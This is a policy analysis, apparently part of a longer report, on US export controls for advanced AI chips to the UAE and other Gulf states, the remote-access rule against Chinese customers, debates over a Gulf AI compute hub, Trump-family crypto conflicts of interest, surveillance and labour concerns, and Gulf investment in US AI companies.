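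The figure was well below the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had wanted, but it was large by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia's published speeds imply a score of about 60,000 for a GB300, so G42's share alone was more than two and a half times the basic allocation for the whole UAE. G42 could have applied for more under that rule by meeting the rule's security standards.

According to Pietsch, Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance. It has not published the requirements. According to Just Security, the department reportedly held back the approvals until it had pressed the UAE to act on its investment pledges, and American officials were also concerned about G42's reported ties to Huawei. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the sale as part of a broader "Compute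 Diplomacy". Neither company appears to have published how many chips it has received.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile technology, and into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies and has the widest exceptions from licensing (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the two countries' military partnership, Emirati support in the war with Iran and the UAE's commitment to stop the diversion of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States.

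For AI chips, the new country group makes little difference by itself. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted particular buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
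| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence |

The government agencies and the eight American companies, but not G42 and Core42, can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces individual licences for many other sensitive goods.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no role in that decision, although both review ordinary licences.

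Just Security's contributors wrote that the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. Lawyers have read it more narrowly. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concludes that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced computing items to the UAE. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* stresses that the strategic trade exception requires every end user to be on the list, and the exemption for chips has the same condition. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* counts only two approved commercial Emirati companies.

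The rule's text supports the lawyers' reading for the country as a whole, since most Emirati companies still need a licence, as they did before July. But "near-unfettered" is a fair description of G42's position until April 2027, because the rule doesn't limit how many chips G42 can buy and attaches none of the earlier licences' security conditions. The Just Security article goes too far when it extends this description to "state-backed Emirati companies like G42". Even G42's subsidiary Khazna is not on the list by name, and the rule approves subsidiaries as a group only for the American companies.

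To keep their status automatically, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If the two companies miss the deadline, they will have to apply for approval again. That could affect Stargate UAE even though OpenAI and Oracle would still be on the list, because new deliveries would need a licence if G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI expects.

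### Remote access by Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS could still restrict such rentals through the conditions of a data centre's licence. Just Security's contributors pointed out that the July rule weakened this safeguard because the approved UAE buyers no longer needed licences.

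The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored a limit on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, which would draw less than a megawatt. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so an operator cannot stay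 under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. A data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence at that point. One that already had such a customer has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving that customer. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users.

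The new rule almost certainly covers the approved buyers in the UAE, although it does not mention them. It is in part 744 of the export regulations, which covers forbidden uses and users, and applies to data centres "wherever located". Under the July rule, approval of a UAE buyer does not override part 744. G42 can import chips without a licence for its own use or for most customers, but it would therefore need one to rent several hundred of the newest chips to Alibaba. The same applies to Microsoft or OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.

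Enforcement will depend on identifying the customers. The rule requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a Chinese-owned company can hide behind an intermediary or rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers. BIS has threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could lose its place in Group A:5 if it did.

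The November rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. OpenAI no longer has to consider those controls if it installs its most advanced models in Abu Dhabi.

### The other five members

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman did not receive the UAE's upgrade and remain in Group D:4. The November rule restored that group's licence requirement to the regulations, so Humain needs American approval for each stage of its programme. American companies appear to need approval too. Amazon can send advanced chips to its Emirati data centres without a licence, but not to Bahrain or to the AI hub it plans in Saudi Arabia.

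American companies now face easier terms in some countries that BIS considers a smuggling risk than in Saudi Arabia. The November rule added a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. Morrison Foerster describes no such exemption for Group D:4. Contributors to Just Security expect Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek the UAE's treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects Washington to use the UAE rule as a template.

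If the Gulf states shared a computing pool, moving chips from the UAE to Oman would require a licence. Letting an Omani ministry use Emirati chips over the internet probably would not, since the new remote-access limits are aimed at companies from China and other embargoed countries. But a licence for chips in Saudi Arabia could include stricter conditions on who may use them.

### Living with both powers

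Gulf governments have mostly met American demands at particular companies, while continuing to use Chinese technology elsewhere. G42 promised to remove Huawei equipment, and Humain has pledged not to buy any. But Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and its equipment runs mobile networks across the Gulf. Alibaba has data centres in Dubai and sells cloud services in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture with the telecoms company STC. China is also the largest buyer of Saudi oil, which gives the Saudi government a reason not to exclude Chinese companies altogether.

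The United States has had less success with broader demands. When the UAE wanted to buy F-35 fighter jets, American officials pressed it to remove Huawei from its mobile networks, and the UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. Separating one AI company from Huawei is much cheaper than rebuilding a national telephone network, and it leaves the rest of the country's Chinese technology in place.

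Huawei's own AI chips are a riskier choice for Gulf buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules. A Gulf company that installed them might face penalties and lose its Nvidia supply.

Chinese AI models are harder to keep out than Chinese hardware, because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Saudi Aramco has installed DeepSeek's model in a Saudi data centre. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The chip rules do not forbid either use. A downloaded model can run entirely on local machines, without giving its Chinese developer any computing power or data. But G42, which has promised to stop relying on Chinese hardware, still depends on Chinese research when it builds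 on Qwen.

Gulf investors have also looked for partners outside the United States and China. MGX has increased its investment in a data centre in Paris with the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco has invested in the French quantum-computing company Pasqal, according to Just Security.

Little public evidence shows whether G42 and Humain have kept their promises. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have built compliance systems to meet American security requirements. Neither BIS nor the companies appear to have published an inspection or audit. The UAE's upgrade suggests the administration was satisfied, but it is weak evidence of compliance because BIS also cited the country's help in the war. Just Security's contributors found no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on China in return. They also warned that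 the United States can now see less of what happens to the chips because it gave up the licence conditions for approved buyers.

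## Should the Gulf become an AI compute hub?

Supporters of a Gulf compute hub think the region can supply power and money that American AI companies lack at home. They also expect countries that use American chips and cloud services to stay close to Washington, and think those refused access will turn to China. Critics answer that the chips could end up serving China, that American developers need them more, and that Gulf governments would gain leverage over American companies.

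### The case for a hub

Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasters expect that share to triple by 2028. Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue in *If Compute is the New Oil* that slow permits and crowded grids are pushing companies abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE offer cheap energy and lighter regulation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave their argument some support in November 2025 when he said the company had chips it could not plug in for lack of power.

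Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) replied in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, published in Foreign Policy, that the American shortage is largely due to permitting, which regulators can fix. Failing that, they argued, companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. Their later economic model slightly favoured an Emirati site, but the war has probably eliminated that advantage.

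Gulf capital is a weaker reason to build data centres in the Gulf than it seems, because money is easier to move abroad than electricity. Abu Dhabi's MGX is helping to fund OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States, where G42 has also built most of its computing capacity.

Extending American influence through AI exports is official US policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the whole American AI stack of chips, cloud services and models. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that well-executed deals would tie the Gulf states to American technology and steer their capital towards American AI. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that whoever builds first sets the standards, and the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* describes the projects as an infrastructure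 alliance. Yacoubian and Zabin also expect Emirati companies to take American technology into Africa, where the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI.

This influence would come mostly from the difficulty of switching providers. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which residents use to renew licences and reach health services, is a joint product of G42, Microsoft and OpenAI, and moving it to a Chinese cloud would be slow and expensive. G42's break with Huawei suggests that access to American chips can change what a company buys, but that access has had less effect on what the UAE does as a country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that the Chinese and Emirati air forces have trained together in Xinjiang. They also find it revealing that Beijing, which usually objects when a country shuns Chinese technology, did not protest when G42 dropped Huawei.

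The warning about China has supporters in industry, Congress and think tanks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued that buyers facing export restrictions would turn to Chinese suppliers. A group of Republican senators made the same point in April 2025 when they asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the Diffusion Rule. Soliman (2025) wrote that turning away willing partners would create a vacuum that China would be "quick to fill". The American Security Project, another Washington think tank, argued that the United States had already ceded influence over the Gulf's AI sector to China through broad export controls.

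For chips, the warning is hard to reconcile with China's output. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that China could not make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year, an eighth of the number needed to fill the Abu Dhabi campus. Output has probably grown since then, but Chinese companies still seek to rent American chips, a practice that the November 2026 rule limits. Their demand suggests that China still has few chips to spare.

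The warning is more convincing for AI models, where Yacoubian and Zabin consider China a viable alternative. But Gulf companies already run Chinese models while buying American chips, so selling them more chips would not obviously stop them from using Chinese models.

### Objections and replies

The objection with the most support in Congress is that chips, or the models running on them, will reach China. Republicans raised it before Trump's deals. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to look into G42 in January 2024. His successor, John Moolenaar, called in May 2025 for verifiable guardrails on the Gulf agreements.

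Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, made the case at greatest length in an August 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren wrote that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes, and that smugglers have long used it to move controlled goods to China and Iran. Career staff had reportedly advised against the upgrade. The letter also cites a report that American agencies had intercepted communications in which China planned to use its relationship with G42 to steal technology.

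Some of the charges against G42 are less well supported. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report from Senate Banking Committee Democrats, alleges that the company supplied "U.S. technology" that improved Chinese missiles, but the Financial Times article it cites for this claim has "UAE technology" in its headline.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to concerns about smuggling in 2025 by saying that AI servers fill racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector can visit the site and count them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns about China, according to a news report reprinted by the crypto exchange MEXC.

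Counting racks is a good way to address smuggling if someone actually does it, but it doesn't stop a Chinese customer from renting the chips from abroad or a thief from copying a model's weights. The July 2026 rule weakened safeguards by removing licence conditions for G42 and other approved buyers, while the November rule restored a limit on large Chinese customers. The November rule also weakened protection for weights by cancelling the unenforced federal controls, which leaves mainly the companies to protect them.

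Another objection is that chips are scarce. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could find, so a chip sold to a Gulf company was one that an American company did not get. Warren and a Republican senator, Jim Banks, used similar reasoning to back a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. It mainly targeted sales to China, and Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill.

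Supporters of a Gulf hub usually reply that American companies will use most of the chips themselves. That is the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, and if American sites are short of power, companies may be able to run chips there that they could not run in Virginia. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect a "race to the bottom" in which each developer goes abroad because its rivals have. The Diffusion Rule's limit on how much computing a hyperscaler could place in one country would have slowed such a race. BIS has rescinded that limit and has not replaced it for the Gulf.

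The last major objection is that a compute hub could give Gulf governments leverage over the United States. A government that hosts a large share of American computing could threaten to tax it, cut its power or demand access to it, and Washington might make concessions on other issues to keep it running. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare this to the decades in which dependence on oil distorted American foreign policy. They also worry that Gulf AI programmes could erode Israel's military advantage.

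Yacoubian and Zabin think the comparison with oil has limits, because computing depends on chips, software, energy and buildings, and no one country controls them all. The Gulf states would need new American chips every few years as old ones wore out or became outdated. This is a fair reply as long as the Gulf's share of computing stays small, which is why a cap was proposed. A company that trained its main model in Abu Dhabi could not wait several years for American pressure to work.

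Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf with partners such as G42, but kept the largest ones elsewhere and limited Emirati companies to enough chips for models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would have stopped investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors, passed their own export-control laws and let American officials check how the chips were used. The July rule does not limit G42's purchases, and Just Security's contributors could not identify what larger American security interest it served.

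### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Critics have another explanation for these terms, which is Sheikh Tahnoon's investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, representatives of Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family had founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The price valued the company at about $1 billion when its only product was its own cryptocurrency. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, and *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it.

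According to Senate Banking Democrats, at least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

In a further deal in May 2025, MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer holds dollars to back it and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. That month, the administration also dropped the Diffusion Rule and reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. The November approval for G42 and the July 2026 rule came later.

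Democrats have used most of the tools open to a minority:

- In February 2026 House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate. Warren asked the Treasury whether the stake needed a foreign-investment review, The Defiant reported.
- In June five senior Democrats asked Republican committee chairmen for hearings, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.
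- In July Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, put Trump's gain from the deal at $263 million, citing his financial disclosure, and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify.

Everyone accused denies wrongdoing. Trump told reporters "I don't know about it" and said his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). The White House says his children manage his assets in a trust and that there is no conflict. A World Liberty spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any role in the deal, and the company called any link to the chip decisions "100% false". Both were still denying a conflict in late November, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces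 Fresh Questions* (2026).

The public evidence does not show that the money secured approval for the chips. A CNBC article, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found nothing in the July rule to suggest the dealings had influenced it. Dropping the Diffusion Rule helped most countries, and Nvidia had wanted it gone. Humain, which had no known stake in World Liberty, also won approval for as many chips as G42 on the same day.

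The conflict of interest remains. Trump can still profit from a trust run by his children, and Witkoff still owned his stake in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Murphy call Witkoff a "chief architect" of the chip deal. *Conflict Coin*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, also raises the constitutional clause that bars federal officials from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Because the stake was secret, Congress could not take it into account when the administration announced the chip agreement.

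### Surveillance, online speech and labour

The human rights objection applies even if no chips reach China. Police in Abu Dhabi and Dubai use systems called Falcon Eye and Oyoon, which connect thousands of cameras to software that recognises faces and analyses behaviour. Yacoubian and Zabin warn that such tools could further restrict political speech in states that punish dissent severely.

In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner, received text messages with links that would have installed Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, on his phone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the attempt. A court jailed Mansoor for ten years in 2018 over his social media posts, and another gave him 15 more in 2024 after a mass trial. The UAE has called reports that it used Pegasus against journalists and other individuals "categorically false".

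Senate Banking Democrats write that Xiao, G42's chief executive, used to run an app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. The makers of the app, a messaging service called ToTok, denied the charge.

A Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death in 2023 for posts on X and YouTube, and the courts later reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that he was ashamed of the case and blamed bad laws, which he said he was changing. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on data about the government's critics. Saudi officials obtained that data from a company in California, and they would have more ways to get such data from a data centre under Saudi law.

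Human rights organisations have focused on that risk. In 2021, Access Now, Human Rights Watch and more than 30 other groups asked Google to halt a planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Google replied that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and acted on it. It did not publish the assessment, and it opened the region in 2023. That year, Human Rights Watch asked Microsoft to hold off on a similar project.

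Construction also raises labour concerns, because migrant workers build most large projects in the Gulf under sponsorship systems that tie their legal status to an employer. In 2024 Human Rights Watch documented unpaid wages, illegal recruitment fees and dangerous heat on Saudi Arabia's giant projects, including Neom, where Humain has a campus under construction. Neom says its contractors must follow a code based on Saudi law and international labour standards. No rights group appears to have published a study of workers at the AI sites.

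Saudi authorities evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe to clear land for Neom. In 2020, security forces killed one man who refused to leave. Officials said he had fired first.

The published terms of the Gulf chip deals do not appear to include a human rights condition. The Commerce Department described the November 2025 terms as security and reporting requirements. BIS has considered human rights in most licence reviews since 2020, but it does not review sales that need no licence. The July rule therefore removed this check for Emirati government agencies, possibly including some that carry out surveillance.

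Withholding chips would not shut down Falcon Eye, which dates from 2016 and does not need the newest hardware. The larger risk comes from language models, which could read and summarise more intercepted messages than any police force has the staff to handle. An American supplier can at least cut off an abusive customer, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it disabled services for an Israeli military unit. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the surveillance, and no supplier could cut off a Gulf agency that ran a downloaded model on its own chips.

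### Gulf shareholders in AI companies

Gulf states have also bought shares in the American companies that build the most advanced models. Abu Dhabi has the widest holdings, through MGX, a fund that G42 and Mubadala set up in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The fund aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

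| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Invested in 2025, co-led the $122 billion round in 2026 | Co-led the $30 billion round in February 2026, joined the $65 billion round that followed | Joined the last funding round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | | Joined three rounds from September 2025 | Invested in December 2024 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | | | $3 billion in February 2026 |
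| Oman Investment Authority | | | Invested in December 2024 |

Abu Dhabi's MGX took part in the $122 billion round, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI*, and Zawya listed Qatar's investments in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI before its holding became SpaceX shares.

Anthropic's acceptance of Gulf money was the most disputed, because the company had earlier turned some down. In March 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Anthropic did not object to Mubadala, which bought about $500 million of the shares. Semafor's summary that Anthropic at first ruled out "the region's money" is therefore too broad.

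In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals without some of that money. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and that critics would call it hypocritical. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

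Amodei still opposed large data centres in the Gulf. He wanted investors who would receive only a financial return, whereas a government that hosted the computing could gain control of it and might use it. He also saw a danger in the money itself, because a company that hopes for a fund's next investment may find it harder to refuse the fund's requests. His answer was to take what Anthropic could get without conditions and refuse if investors asked for more.

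Qatar invested two months later, and MGX followed in February 2026. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts the fund among the main beneficiaries of Anthropic's November public offering. No Saudi state fund appears among Anthropic's known backers.

These holdings do not amount to control. The $65 billion round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so all its investors together bought less than 7 percent of the company. Anthropic sold about 8 percent in the $30 billion round, also to many buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. MGX has more say at TikTok's American joint venture, where it holds 15 percent and a board seat.

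The influence that worried Amodei depends on how badly a company needs new investment. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in Anthropic's accounts, against roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, and a listed company can also raise money from the public. OpenAI is more exposed to Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI had just signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a new funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which owns part of OpenAI, and G42, which is building its data centre. He could put pressure on OpenAI through either company without having a vote on OpenAI's board.
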